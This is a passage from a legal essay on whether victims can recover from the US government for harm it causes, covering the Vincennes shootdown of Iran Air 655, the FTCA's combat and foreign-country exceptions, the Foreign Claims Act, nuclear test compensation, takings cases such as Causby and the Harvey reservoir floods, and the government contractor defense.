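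In the last minute, a sailor began to report that the plane was descending toward the ship, though his own console would have shown it climbing. By the end he was shouting. The large screen could not display altitude, so Rogers relied on his crew for it. His air warfare adviser repeated the reports without checking the console in front of him. Rogers was also directing the battle with the gunboats, one of his two guns had jammed, and the ship had made a sharp turn at 30 knots.

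Rogers fired two missiles when the plane was 10 nautical miles away, less than four minutes after he first heard of it. The plane was at 12,950 feet and still climbing. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the plane passed through as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit.

Medical officers who advised the investigation called the crew's error "scenario fulfillment." Once the sailor who reported the descent was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that the makers had never claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type.

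Fogarty found no negligence by any American sailor and wrote that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly toward a battle. The commanders who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the false report that the plane was descending had mattered. General George Crist, who led the US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, and he censured the air warfare adviser for passing it on unchecked. Crowe doubted that it changed the outcome, because Rogers still faced an approaching, unidentified plane that did not answer. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe and had the censure withdrawn.

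A court might have disagreed with Fogarty about negligence. Failing to check a number on a console is more like misreading a gauge than making policy, so the families could reasonably have argued that the discretionary-function exception didn't apply. Because of the combatant-activities exception, no judge had to decide either question.

### The families' lawsuits

Relatives of four passengers sued the United States and twelve defense contractors in Los Angeles, and their claims included strict liability. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), Judge Tashima of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. The families argued that they accepted the decision to send warships to the Gulf and objected only to the Navy's carelessness in carrying it out. Tashima thought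 this made no difference, because judges have no standard for deciding how much care a crew should take in battle.

Three years later, in *Koohi*, the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in a suit by other relatives. Judge Reinhardt pointed to *The Paquete Habana* (1900), in which the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats and ordered their return. He also thought that awarding damages would interfere less with the military than dictating how it operates. The court could therefore hear a case about combat if Congress had consented to the suit, but Reinhardt held that Congress had not.

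Reinhardt held that the *Vincennes* had been engaged in combat in a time of war, and that it did not matter which side had started the fight or whether the ship was in Iranian waters. (The crew had told the airliner in its warnings that the ship was in international waters, but the government later told the International Court of Justice that it had been in Iran's.) Carelessness did not matter either, because the exception depends on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance." He added that the government would be immune even if the crew had shot down a civilian plane deliberately, as long as they did so to further a military objective or to defend lives or property.

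The families also relied on the Public Vessels Act, a separate waiver for claims about government ships, which has no combat exception. Reinhardt read one into it because most claims about naval ships fall under that Act instead of the FTCA, so without one the FTCA's reference to "naval forces" would have almost no effect. That is a good point about what Congress probably wanted, but it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's refusal in *Martin* to add an unlisted defense to the FTCA. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed only with the result, reasoned more simply that the Public Vessels Act makes the government liable in certain cases where the owner of a private ship would be. He knew of no case that applied it to a warship in combat.

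The court also dismissed the claims against the companies that built Aegis, but contractors may now have less protection after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

### Does tort law belong in combat?

Reinhardt gave three reasons for thinking that Congress wanted to keep tort law out of combat. One was that fear of being sued makes people more cautious, which Congress did not want in battle. Rogers had good reason not to wait, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had attacked another American ship, the *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. If Flight 655 had been an F-14, waiting could have led to deaths.

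But the Treasury, not Rogers, would have paid any judgment, and the Navy could have responded by preparing its crews better, without asking them to hesitate. Fogarty recommended such changes, including an option to show altitude on the large screen and exercises in which crews had to tell airliners from attackers. He did so without any threat of liability, so it is unclear whether lawsuits would have added much.

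Reinhardt's best argument was that, because war harms so many innocent people, it makes little sense to compensate only those harmed by American forces' negligence. A family that loses its home to an accurate strike on the barracks next door has lost the same thing as a family that loses its home to a stray missile, so letting only the second family sue would be arbitrary. But this is also an argument for compensating both families, which Congress could do whether or not anyone was negligent.

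His last reason was that few Americans would want to punish service members for harming enemy soldiers or civilians while defending themselves. This is a weak reason for government immunity, because existing law already bars punitive damages and negligence suits against the sailors.

These reasons are strongest when the victims are enemy forces. Kleinfeld doubted that Congress wanted the government to owe care to "those against whom our armed forces are deployed in combat," a description that fits a fighter pilot much better than an airline passenger. Reinhardt wrote that the victims of war are "usually enemy citizens," but about 40 of the people on Flight 655 were not Iranian. The exception still covers all of them because it applies to "any claim," regardless of the victim's nationality or whether the victim was fighting, so an American passenger's family would also have lost.

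### The voluntary offer and the settlement

On July 11, 1988, President Reagan offered to compensate the families *ex gratia*, as a favor rather than a legal obligation. The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) still called the ship's conduct "justifiable defensive actions." The administration wanted the money to reach the families through a third party such as the Red Cross. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that it decided to pay nothing for the aircraft because Iran's government owned the airline.

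Past payments gave little guidance on the amount. Israel had paid $30,000 for each victim when it shot down a Libyan airliner in 1973, while the United States was asking Iraq for about $800,000 for each sailor killed on the *Stark*. A State Department lawyer told a House committee that the administration was not considering anything near the *Stark* figure. The Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Cool to Payments for Iran Air Victims* reports that the pilot's sister-in-law, Nahid Sadeghi, urged the committee not to tie the payments to other disputes with Iran because she did not think its government cared about the victims.

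A year after the attack, the State Department offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full-time and $100,000 for each other victim. The Los Angeles Times (1989) compared this with the *Stark* settlement, in which Iraq agreed to pay an average of about $740,000 for each sailor. The families could not negotiate. Papers Past's *Crash compo. offered* reports that the State Department expected five other governments to accept the offer for their citizens, but would delay payments to Iranian families until it had a suitable intermediary.

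Iran had already sued the United States in May 1989 at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on who was responsible. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The United States repeated its "deep regret" over the deaths but did not admit liability, and under the agreement the settlement is not a legal precedent.

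The families' share averages about $249,000 per victim, close to the top of the 1989 offer before allowing for inflation. Most of the remaining $70 million settled other disputes between the two governments, but it is unclear how much of it was for the aircraft. According to The Independent's *Iran compensated for downing of plane*, the State Department said no American money would go to Iran's government, while Iran's news agency said $30 million was for the plane.

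The Iranian families were paid largely because their government sued on their behalf in that court, where only states can bring claims. Civilians in later wars have usually had to depend on the military's goodwill. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders made condolence payments, typically no more than a few thousand dollars for a death. These payments were also voluntary and involved no admission of fault, so a family that received nothing could not sue for payment.

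## What recourse is there for harm done abroad?

People injured in other countries usually can't sue the United States, even when the injury had nothing to do with combat. The foreign-country exception bars "any claim arising in a foreign country," no matter how careless the government's employees were or whether the victim is American. Some victims can ask the US military for payment or sue in their own countries' courts. Others have had to rely on their governments to negotiate for them.

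### A leased air base and a crevasse

Mark Spelar, a flight engineer for an American airline, died in October 1946 when his plane crashed on takeoff from Harmon Field, an air base in Newfoundland that the United States held under a 99-year lease from Great Britain. His estate sued the United States, alleging that it had run the airfield negligently. The Federal Tort Claims Act has an exception for claims arising in a foreign country, and in *United States v. Spelar* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a "foreign country" is territory under another nation's sovereignty. The lease gave the United States the use of the base but not sovereignty over it, so the exception barred the suit.

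Less than a year earlier, the Court had held that bases in the same leased group were American "possessions" under a federal wage law. Justice Jackson complained that a worker at Harmon Field could now sue for unpaid overtime because the base was a possession, but could not sue for an injury because the base was in a foreign country. He agreed that Spelar's estate should lose and thought the wage case had been wrongly decided.

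An early draft of the exception barred only claims by foreigners. In 1942 the Attorney General had it widened to cover all claimants, because the FTCA relies on local tort law and his department did not want federal liability to depend on foreign law. When a congressman asked what would happen if a federal employee committed a tort in England, the Justice Department's witness answered that the claim would have to go to the congressional committee that handled private bills.

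Antarctica has no sovereign, so under the definition in *Spelar* it should not have counted as a foreign country. John Smith, a carpenter for a National Science Foundation contractor at McMurdo Station, was hiking there on his time off when he left the marked route to cross a snow field, fell into a crevasse and died. His widow sued the government for failing to warn of crevasses beyond the marked paths. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, eight to one.

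Chief Justice Rehnquist relied partly on a dictionary that defined "country" as a region or tract of land. This argument is weak, since few people would call an empty ice field a foreign country. Justice Stevens, dissenting, countered with the definition in *Spelar*. Rehnquist's better argument was that the FTCA applies the law of the place where the employee acted, and Antarctica has no tort law. Stevens replied that a court could apply the law of Oregon, where the widow lived, as it would in a suit against a private company. That would have been fairer, but it is hard to reconcile with a statute that specifies the law of the place of the act. Stevens also warned that the ruling could affect people injured by federal negligence in outer space. Victims at sea are in a different position because a separate waiver covers maritime claims.

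### Where does a claim arise?

After *Spelar*, lawyers for people injured abroad looked for a mistake made in the United States. They argued that if an official in Washington gave careless instructions that injured someone in Germany, the claim arose in Washington. Several federal appeals courts accepted this argument, known as the headquarters doctrine, until the Supreme Court rejected it in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004).

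In 1985, kidnappers in Mexico tortured and murdered an agent of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). American officials believed that a Mexican doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain, had kept the agent alive so the interrogation could continue. Mexico would not hand him over, so the DEA hired Mexicans to abduct him and fly him to Texas. After a judge acquitted him, he sued the United States for false arrest. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit under the headquarters doctrine because DEA agents had planned the abduction in California.

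The Supreme Court reversed the decision, and no justice would have allowed the claim. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, worried that people could blame almost any accident abroad on poor training or supervision at home, which would leave little of the exception. He also pointed out that an injury can have more than one legal cause. The planning in California may have caused the abduction, but the men who carried it out in Mexico also caused it.

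Souter read "arising in" to mean the place where the injury happened, because courts had read similar phrases that way in state statutes of the period on filing deadlines. He thought this reading also suited the purpose of the exception, since Congress had wanted to avoid applying foreign law. In 1946 most American courts decided tort cases under the law of the place of injury, so a court that let Alvarez-Machain sue over planning in California could have ended up applying Mexican law. The Court held that the exception bars "all claims based on any injury suffered in a foreign country," wherever the employee acted.

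The 1942 hearing supports Souter less than he suggested. The Justice Department's witness mentioned the law of the place where the wrongful *act* occurred, and the congressman asked about an employee who committed a tort in England. Both remarks fit a rule based on where the employee was. But neither man seems to have considered an act in one country that injures someone in another, so the ordinary usage of the time is better evidence.

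Some courts had proposed keeping the headquarters doctrine for cases where American law would apply anyway. Souter rejected this too, because victims' rights would then depend on which state's choice-of-law rules applied.

### One error, two countries

Suppose a technician at a federal computer laboratory in Nevada skips a required isolation check. A test program escapes over the internet and shuts down ventilators at a hospital in Reno and another in Vancouver, Canada. One patient dies at each hospital.

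The family of the Reno patient can sue under the FTCA and should win if they prove negligence and causation, since the technician had no discretion to skip the check. The family of the Vancouver patient cannot sue under the Act, although the same person made the same mistake at the same desk. This would be true even if the Vancouver patient were an American on vacation, and the family of a Canadian who died in Reno could still sue.

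If a private company ran the laboratory, the Vancouver family could probably sue it in the United States. The court might apply Canadian law, as one court did when a saw negligently designed in Missouri injured someone in Canada.

The reverse case is less certain. If the technician worked in Canada and the only victim was in Reno, the injury would not have occurred in a foreign country, and in *Sosa* the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read the words "act or omission" into the exception. But under the FTCA's waiver, the judge would still look to the law of the place where the technician acted, and Congress hoped to avoid foreign law.

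### Asking the military for payment

The Foreign Claims Act lets the armed forces pay people who live in foreign countries for deaths, injuries and property damage outside the United States. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, is to maintain "friendly relations." Claimants have two years to file, and a commission of military officers or employees decides each claim.

A commission can pay up to $100,000. If a claim is worth more, the head of the military department can pay the first $100,000 and send the rest to the Treasury for payment. Until 1984, amounts above the limit had to go to Congress.

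The Foreign Claims Act does not require fault. It covers harm "incident to noncombat activities" of the armed forces, and a former Air Force rule, *Payment criteria*, stated that "Negligence is not a prerequisite." The current rules omit that sentence, but *Foreign Claims* (1990), for the Air Force, and *Claims payable under the Foreign Claims Act*, for the Army, allow payment for either noncombat activity or a negligent or wrongful act by military personnel. A claimant who relies on noncombat activity therefore doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. However, Air Force commissions generally follow the law of the country where the claim arose, so fault could matter if that country requires it.

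In some ways the Act is more generous than the FTCA. The Army can even pay for harm that most of its employees cause outside the scope of their jobs. But there are many exclusions:

- **Combat:** The Act does not cover harm that results directly or indirectly from American forces in combat. There is an exception for some aircraft accidents on the way to or from a combat mission.
- **Enemy nationals:** People from a country at war with the United States must be found "friendly" before they can receive anything.
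- **Contractors:** The Code of Federal Regulations bars Air Force payments for the negligence of independent contractors.
- **American interests:** The Air Force can also refuse a claim if paying it is "not in the best interest of the United States."

Claimants have little control over the process and must usually accept the offer as full satisfaction of the claim. A commission can reconsider a refusal, but under the Air Force's rules, its denial letter should not mention this. If the host country has an agreement with the United States, it may handle the claim instead, and the United States reimburses an agreed share. This arrangement also excludes harm from combat.

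The Vancouver family's recourse depends largely on who runs the Nevada laboratory. The Act covers the armed forces and civilian employees of the Defense Department, so it would not help if the laboratory belonged to the Department of Energy. If the Air Force ran it, the Act's wording would seem to cover the death, because an Air Force employee caused it and it occurred outside the United States. But the Air Force's rules require the "incident" itself to arise in a foreign country, so a commission might object that the incident was the skipped check in Nevada.

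### Suing in the victim's own courts

The Vancouver family could also sue the United States in Canada, but under international law a country's courts generally cannot hear claims against another state over its governmental acts. This rule, called state immunity, has an exception for commercial dealings, which would rarely cover a weapons program or government laboratory.

Many countries also make an exception for torts on their own territory, though they define the exception differently. Canada's State Immunity Act allows suits over death, bodily injury and property damage that occur in Canada, which should include the Vancouver death. Britain's statute instead requires an act or omission in the United Kingdom. A United Nations convention of 2004, not yet in force, also requires the person responsible to have been in the country at the time. Under either the British statute or the convention,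 the United States would probably be immune from suit over a mistake made entirely in Nevada.

Compensation for harm done by foreign troops is even harder to get. Britain's exception to immunity does not cover visiting armed forces. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity for crimes German forces committed during the Second World War, even though many of them took place in Italy.

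If a foreign court hears the case, *Laird* does not limit it. That decision interprets the terms on which the United States agreed to be sued at home, so a Canadian judge could impose strict liability if Canadian law called for it. But victims may not be able to collect, because a foreign court cannot seize most government property unless the government uses it commercially. Time's *Canada the Rub* describes two Newfoundland motorists who won damages in their own courts after American military vehicles hit their cars, but could not collect the money.

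A victim's government can take up the claim itself, as Iran did over Iran Air Flight 655. Sometimes a treaty makes this easier, as the Space Liability Convention does for damage caused by falling satellites. Otherwise the result depends on what the two governments will agree to.

### What the victims of weapons programs received

On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. Because they were at sea, the foreign-country exception might not have barred their claims, but the discretionary-function exception probably would have, as it later barred claims by people downwind of the Nevada tests.

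The US embassy first suggested paying Japan $150,000. According to a State Department memorandum, Japan put the damage at slightly over $7 million, of which only about $800,000 was direct. The rest was mainly lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. Ambassador John Allison regarded the problem as political rather than legal, and the course of the negotiations supports that view. In *Bikini Compensation* (1954), Assistant Secretary of State Walter Robertson recommended settling for $2 million, explaining that Japan's new minority government faced elections and was unlikely to accept less.

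In notes exchanged with Japan on January 4, 1955, the United States offered the $2 million *ex gratia*, "without reference to the question of legal liability," in full settlement of all Japanese claims (State Department 1955). The money came from foreign aid funds, and Japan decided how to divide it. Most went to the tuna industry, and the fishermen received an average of about $5,500 each.

The Foreign Claims Act was more useful after an accident in Spain. On January 17, 1966, an American B-52 bomber collided with a refueling plane above the village of Palomares. Four hydrogen bombs fell, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The Air Force settled about 500 claims under the Act for roughly $700,000 in total. At the time, it could pay up to $15,000 per claim without going to Congress.

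Two years later, on January 21, 1968, another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. Danish and Greenlandic workers helped clean up the plutonium, and some later blamed it for their illnesses. *Spelar* would have barred an FTCA claim because the base was under Danish sovereignty. In 1995 the Danish government used taxpayers' money to pay about 1,700 workers 50,000 kroner each, then worth about $9,000.

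The Marshall Islanders had by far the largest claims. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in their islands between 1946 and 1958, while it governed them, and moved whole communities off their land. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, along with the treaty that made the islands self-governing, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating the islanders and paid $150 million into a fund. In return, the agreement settled all their claims, including future ones, and barred American courts from hearing them.

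A Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshall Islands then decided what each person and community should receive. It awarded about $2.3 billion, mostly for damage to land, but it could pay only from the fund, which ran out after less than $100 million had been paid. More than $2 billion remains unpaid. The islanders asked Congress in 2000 to add to the fund because the damage was worse than the negotiators had known, and the State Department replied that the United States had no legal duty to pay more. Landowners from Bikini and Enewetak sued over their unpaid awards, but the courts dismissed the cases and the Supreme Court declined to hear them in 2010.

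## Does the Constitution require payment without fault?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation," and an owner who claims a taking does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Congress can refuse to let people sue the government for torts, but it cannot cancel the duty to pay for a taking by statute. But judges have limited takings to harm that the government intended or should have expected, so the Fifth Amendment rarely covers an accident.

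When the government needs a farm for a reservoir, it usually goes to court to condemn the farm and pays the farmer what the land is worth. If it builds the dam and floods the farm without condemning it, the farmer can sue for inverse condemnation, a claim for payment for a taking that the government never formally declared.

The farmer still needs a waiver of immunity, but it comes from the Tucker Act rather than the FTCA. The Tucker Act lets people bring money claims based on the Constitution in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. It excludes "cases ... sounding in tort," as Judge Mayer (2009) quoted in *Cary v. United States*. The FTCA's exceptions do not apply to takings claims, so an official's policy judgment is no defense. The Federal Circuit, which hears the appeals, has also held that the government's statutory immunity for flood damage does not bar takings claims.

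### The chicken farm

The Causbys raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 the military began using the airport, and the approach to one runway crossed their land at 83 feet, 18 feet above the tallest tree. Bombers and fighters flew over in large numbers, and their landing lights lit up the farm at night. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright. The family lost sleep and had to give up the business.

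The Court of Claims decided that the government had taken an easement, a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose, and awarded $2,000. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), Justice William Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed that there had been a taking. He rejected the ancient doctrine that a landowner owns everything above the land, which would make every flight across the country a series of trespasses. But owners need the air just above the ground to build houses and grow trees. Flights are therefore a taking, whether or not the flying is careless, if they are "so low and so frequent" that they directly interfere with the use of the land.

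Douglas measured the taking by the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. He sent the case back because the lower court had not properly determined whether the easement was permanent, which would affect its price.

Justice Black, joined by Justice Harold Burton, thought noise and glare were at most a tort. He pointed out that nobody would say a noisy highway had taken the houses beside it. This is a good objection, because Douglas accepted that people beside a railroad usually receive nothing for noise and smoke. A farmer just outside the flight path might have lost as many chickens as the Causbys and had no claim. But the military was regularly using the space above the Causbys' land, much as if it had built an elevated railway there, and that difference matters under the Fifth Amendment.

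### Temporary flooding

The Supreme Court later held that an invasion does not have to be permanent. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission owned 23,000 acres of forest downstream from a federal dam. The dam's manual set how much water to release in each season, but from 1993 to 2000 the Army Corps of Engineers departed from it at farmers' request, according to Justia's *AR Game & Fish Comm'n v. United States* (2012). The releases kept the forest flooded into the growing season and damaged or destroyed more than 18 million board feet of timber.

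Justice Ginsburg (2012), in *Arkansas Game & Fish Commission v. United States*, wrote for all eight justices who took part. They held that temporary flooding can be a taking, depending on several factors:

- how long the flooding lasts
- whether the government intended it or could have foreseen it
- what kind of land it is
- what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing in it
- how severely the flooding interferes with its use

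The government had warned that such claims would multiply. Ginsburg replied that the decision "augurs no deluge of takings liability," as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Temporary Flooding May Be a Taking* reported. The Commission eventually received compensation for its trees.

### Where a taking ends and a tort begins

A government truck that hits a fence damages private property but does not take it. The Federal Circuit explained the difference between damage and a taking in a dispute about rainwater in West Virginia. In 1993 the Postal Service finished a building uphill from a shopping center, and the building's roofs and pavement increased the runoff onto the center's land by at least 70 percent. The center's owner, Ridge Line, built a pond to hold the water, and the Postal Service refused its request to share the cost.

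The trial judge rejected Ridge Line's claim because the water had not permanently occupied the land. Judge Michel (2003), in *Ridge Line, Inc. v. United States*, sent the case back with a two-part test:

1. The government must have intended to invade the property, or the invasion must be the "direct, natural, or probable result" of something it authorized.
2. The invasion must give the government a benefit at the owner's expense, or at least interfere with the owner's use of the property for an extended period. An injury that merely lowers the property's value is not enough.

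Under the second part, Michel also considered how often the invasion happens. Floods bound to recur may amount to a taking, but one or two floods usually do not.

Most accidents fail both parts. In the earlier example of the federal rocket-fuel plant, a technician skips a valve test and a tank bursts. The agency authorized the plant but not the explosion, which happened once and was useless to the agency. The neighbors have a negligence claim, not a takings claim. If the agency instead fires test engines every week, knowing that the vibration makes the nearest houses unusable, the owners of those houses may have a takings claim even though everyone did their job carefully.

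Finally, suppose the technician performs every test and the tank bursts anyway because of a flaw nobody could have found. The neighbors can't win under the FTCA because nobody was negligent, and they can't show a taking because the agency had no reason to expect the explosion. The Fifth Amendment therefore does not replace strict liability in accidents like this one, where victims most need it because they can't prove negligence.

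### Creating a risk

Victims of such an explosion might argue that the agency knew an accident was possible and went ahead. Property owners near San Diego made a similar argument after the Cedar Fire of 2003. A lost hunter started the fire to signal rescuers, and it killed 15 people and burned 2,232 homes. The owners blamed the U.S. Forest Service for putting out small fires for decades, which let brush build up, and for allowing visitors into the forest.

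Mayer assumed for the sake of argument that the damage was foreseeable but held that there was no taking. The Forest Service had at most taken "a calculated risk," and although its policies had made a large fire more likely, the fire was not their natural result. The hunter's decision to light a fire was a separate cause. The government also gained nothing from the fire, which destroyed the forest it was trying to preserve.

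Later claimants could cite Mayer's statement in the opinion that if the government had deliberately accumulated the fuel, its claim to be blameless for the fire would fail no matter who started it. A neighbor of a federal explosives depot could argue that the government deliberately accumulated the explosives. But the neighbor would still have to satisfy the second part of the test, and it is hard to see what an agency gains when its depot explodes.

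The owners in *Cary* sued only over property, although 15 people had died. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for "private property," which does not include life or health, and the Tucker Act excludes tort claims for death and injury. Even if the Texas City explosion had been a taking, Elizabeth Dalehite could not have recovered for her husband's death, though owners could have recovered for their wrecked buildings.

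### Destruction in war

The government sometimes owes nothing even when it destroys property on purpose. In December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the US Army destroyed several oil companies' storage terminals so that the Japanese could not use them. The government later paid for the fuel and equipment the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not require payment for the terminals. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that the Army had not taken them for its own use, and that owners must bear some of the losses of war.

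Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He saw little difference between destroying property to help win a war and requisitioning food or supplies, which the government has to pay for. His argument is persuasive, since the destruction was deliberate and served the whole country. But the majority's rule reflects the old principle that officials may destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading without paying its owner. In both situations, officials have to act quickly and the property may be lost whatever they do. The rule is harder to defend when the government creates the emergency or has years to plan for it.

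### Hurricane Katrina

In the 1950s and 1960s, the Army Corps of Engineers dug a shipping channel between New Orleans and the Gulf of Mexico. Property owners in St. Bernard Parish and the Lower Ninth Ward said the channel let in salt water that killed the marshes protecting them from storms. Its banks eroded, and the widening channel carried more water toward the city. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, levees beside the channel broke and the owners' neighborhoods flooded.

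One group of owners sued for negligence under the FTCA and won at trial in 2009, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in 2012 under the discretionary-function exception. Another group argued that the government had taken their property, and the Court of Federal Claims awarded them $5.46 million. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in 2018.

In *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States*, Judge Dyk (2018) rejected the owners' takings claim partly because a taking requires government action, so they could not rely on the government's failure to repair the banks or change the channel. Their only remedy for that failure, he wrote, "if any, lies in tort." The Fifth Circuit had ruled out that remedy six years earlier. Owners harmed by poor maintenance can therefore lose a takings claim because their complaint is about negligence, and then lose a negligence claim because the maintenance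 involved policy choices.

The owners also had to prove that digging and using the channel had caused the flood. They compared what happened with what would have happened without the channel. Dyk held that the comparison should also have excluded the levees, because the government had built them to reduce the same risk. The levees had prevented earlier floods, and the owners offered no evidence that the channel and levees together left them worse off than if the government had done nothing.

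This rule is sensible because without it, an agency that greatly reduces flooding could owe money to people whom it protected imperfectly. But the rule also lets the government offset a danger it created against protection it provided through a separate project. An owner who relied on the levees when buying a house may find little comfort in knowing that the area would have been worse without them. The government's evidence suggests that many of the owners might have lost under either comparison. It indicated that some properties would have flooded almost as badly without the channel, while others would have had one to three feet less water.

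The U.S. government's *Brief of the Government MRGO Takings Case* (2017) had also argued that flooding from one unprecedented hurricane is a tort, not a taking. Dyk did not need to decide that question, but it came up again after a hurricane in Houston.

### Hurricane Harvey

The Army Corps of Engineers finished two dams, Addicks and Barker, west of Houston in the 1940s to protect the city downstream. Their reservoirs are usually dry and fill when it rains. The Corps knew that a very large storm would push water beyond the land it planned to buy. It decided against buying more because "the savings in annual interest would be in excess of the probable damages." People later built houses on the land the Corps had not bought, and many buyers did not know they were inside a reservoir.

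In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped about 31 inches of rain on the area in four days. Water behind the dams spread into the upstream neighborhoods. The Corps then opened the gates, and water flooded houses downstream along Buffalo Bayou. The courts separated the two groups of owners because the government had flooded one by holding water back and the other by releasing it.

The upstream owners won first, in 2019, when a judge of the Court of Federal Claims found a taking of all 13 properties chosen as test cases. The Federal Circuit upheld that ruling in *Ablan v. United States* on December 22, 2025. The government called the flood an isolated event, but the judges held that one flood is enough when a dam's design makes more floods inevitable. By building and operating the dams this way, the government had acquired a permanent right to store water on private land. They added that the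 owners would have won even if the flooding counted as temporary, because every factor in *Arkansas Game and Fish* favored them.

The government also argued that it had acted out of necessity. The Federal Circuit answered that the flood was not an unforeseen emergency, since the Corps had planned for one like it. The dams helped people downstream at the expense of people upstream, and the public as a whole should bear that cost.

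The awards were smaller than that principle might suggest. A trial judge had awarded six of the test owners a total of $454,535.03, or about $76,000 each on average, plus interest. The appeals court accepted payment for the permanent loss in property value and for damaged buildings and belongings, but not for a landlord's lost rent or the cost of living elsewhere during repairs. It also let the government subtract emergency aid that owners had received. But it ordered the trial judge to reconsider his decision that the government's right to flood one owner's land was worth nothing.

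The case may not be over. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear it in April 2026. In July, Chief Justice John Roberts extended the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review to August 7, and a request for a second extension followed.

The downstream owners' case took longer. In 2020 a judge dismissed their claims because they had no property right to "perfect flood control." The Federal Circuit revived the claims in *Milton v. United States* (2022), in an opinion by Judge Cunningham. On April 22, 2026, Judge Loren Smith ruled for the owners of 12 test properties, finding both a temporary and a permanent taking (ELR, *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs*, 2026). The government argued that it had to release the water to protect the dams, but Smith cited an engineering report that found no significant threat to them (KEDT, *Judge rules federal operator caused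 excessive damage to downstream homeowners*, 2026).

Smith left the amount of compensation for a later stage. In *Williams Hart & Boundas, LLP and Easterby Law, Announce Favorable Ruling* (2026), two of the owners' law firms estimated it at hundreds of millions of dollars for their clients. The firms have a stake in the result, and the upstream awards are another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

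The downstream owners may also face the comparison that defeated the Katrina claims. Smith found that their properties flooded more than they would have if the gates had stayed closed. If an appeals court applies Dyk's rule, the owners might have to show that their properties flooded more than they would have if the government had never built the dams. That would be harder, because the dams existed to protect them.

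The upstream owners did not have this problem, since the dams put water on their land that would otherwise have flowed toward the city. Their case also differs from the Katrina litigation because the dams worked as the Corps intended, while the New Orleans levees failed. Takings law is most useful to people harmed by a government project that operates as planned.

### California's broader rule

Some states are more generous. California's constitution requires compensation when a public body has "taken or damaged" private property for public use, and its courts have sometimes applied this without requiring fault or foreseeability. In *Albers v. County of Los Angeles* (1965), a county road project set off a landslide that destroyed homes at Portuguese Bend. The California Supreme Court held that the county had to pay for physical damage caused by the project as deliberately designed and built,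 whether or not the damage was foreseeable. It reasoned that the public should share the cost instead of leaving it to a few owners.

This comes close to strict liability for public works, but later decisions narrowed it. In *Belair v. Riverside County Flood Control District* (1988), a levee failed in an area with a history of flooding. The court required the owners to prove that the public agencies had acted unreasonably, partly because automatic liability could discourage agencies from building flood protection. In *City of Oroville v. Superior Court* (2019), sewage backed up into a dental office that lacked a required safety valve. The court ruled for the city and said that owners must show that an inherent risk in the design, construction or maintenance of a public project was a substantial cause of the damage.

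Even the original *Albers* rule covered only property damage caused by a project as designed, so it would not have helped people injured by an employee's mistake. The rule also does not bind the federal government. If a federal road had caused the same landslide, the owners would have had to meet the *Ridge Line* test, and they would probably have lost if nobody could have predicted the landslide.

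## Can victims sue the contractors instead?

Victims can often sue a company that works for the government, because the company has no sovereign immunity of its own. Private firms built the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system and ran the plants that made the Texas City fertilizer, and a government AGI project would probably rely on AI companies. State tort law, including strict liability, applies to these companies unless federal law protects them. Their main protection is the government contractor defense, which shields a contractor sued for doing what the federal government directed. If a victim wins, taxpayers may still pay, because the government may have promised to cover the contractor's liability.

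### The dikes on the Missouri

The government hired a construction company to improve navigation on the Missouri River. The company built dikes that pushed the current toward the Yearsley family's land in Nebraska, and used the paddle wheels of its steamboats to speed up the erosion. The river carried away about 95 acres.

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a contractor owed nothing to a family whose land its work had eroded, because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had only carried it out. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that if the erosion was a taking, the family's remedy was to sue the government. He did not decide whether it was a taking. The appeals court had already concluded that it was not, so the family may have had no claim against anyone.

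A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to authorize the work. Detainees at an immigration detention center in Colorado relied on the first limit when they sued the GEO Group, the private company that ran the center. They alleged that GEO made them clean common areas without pay and punished refusals with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The trial judge found that GEO's contract did not require that policy, so *Yearsley* did not protect the company.

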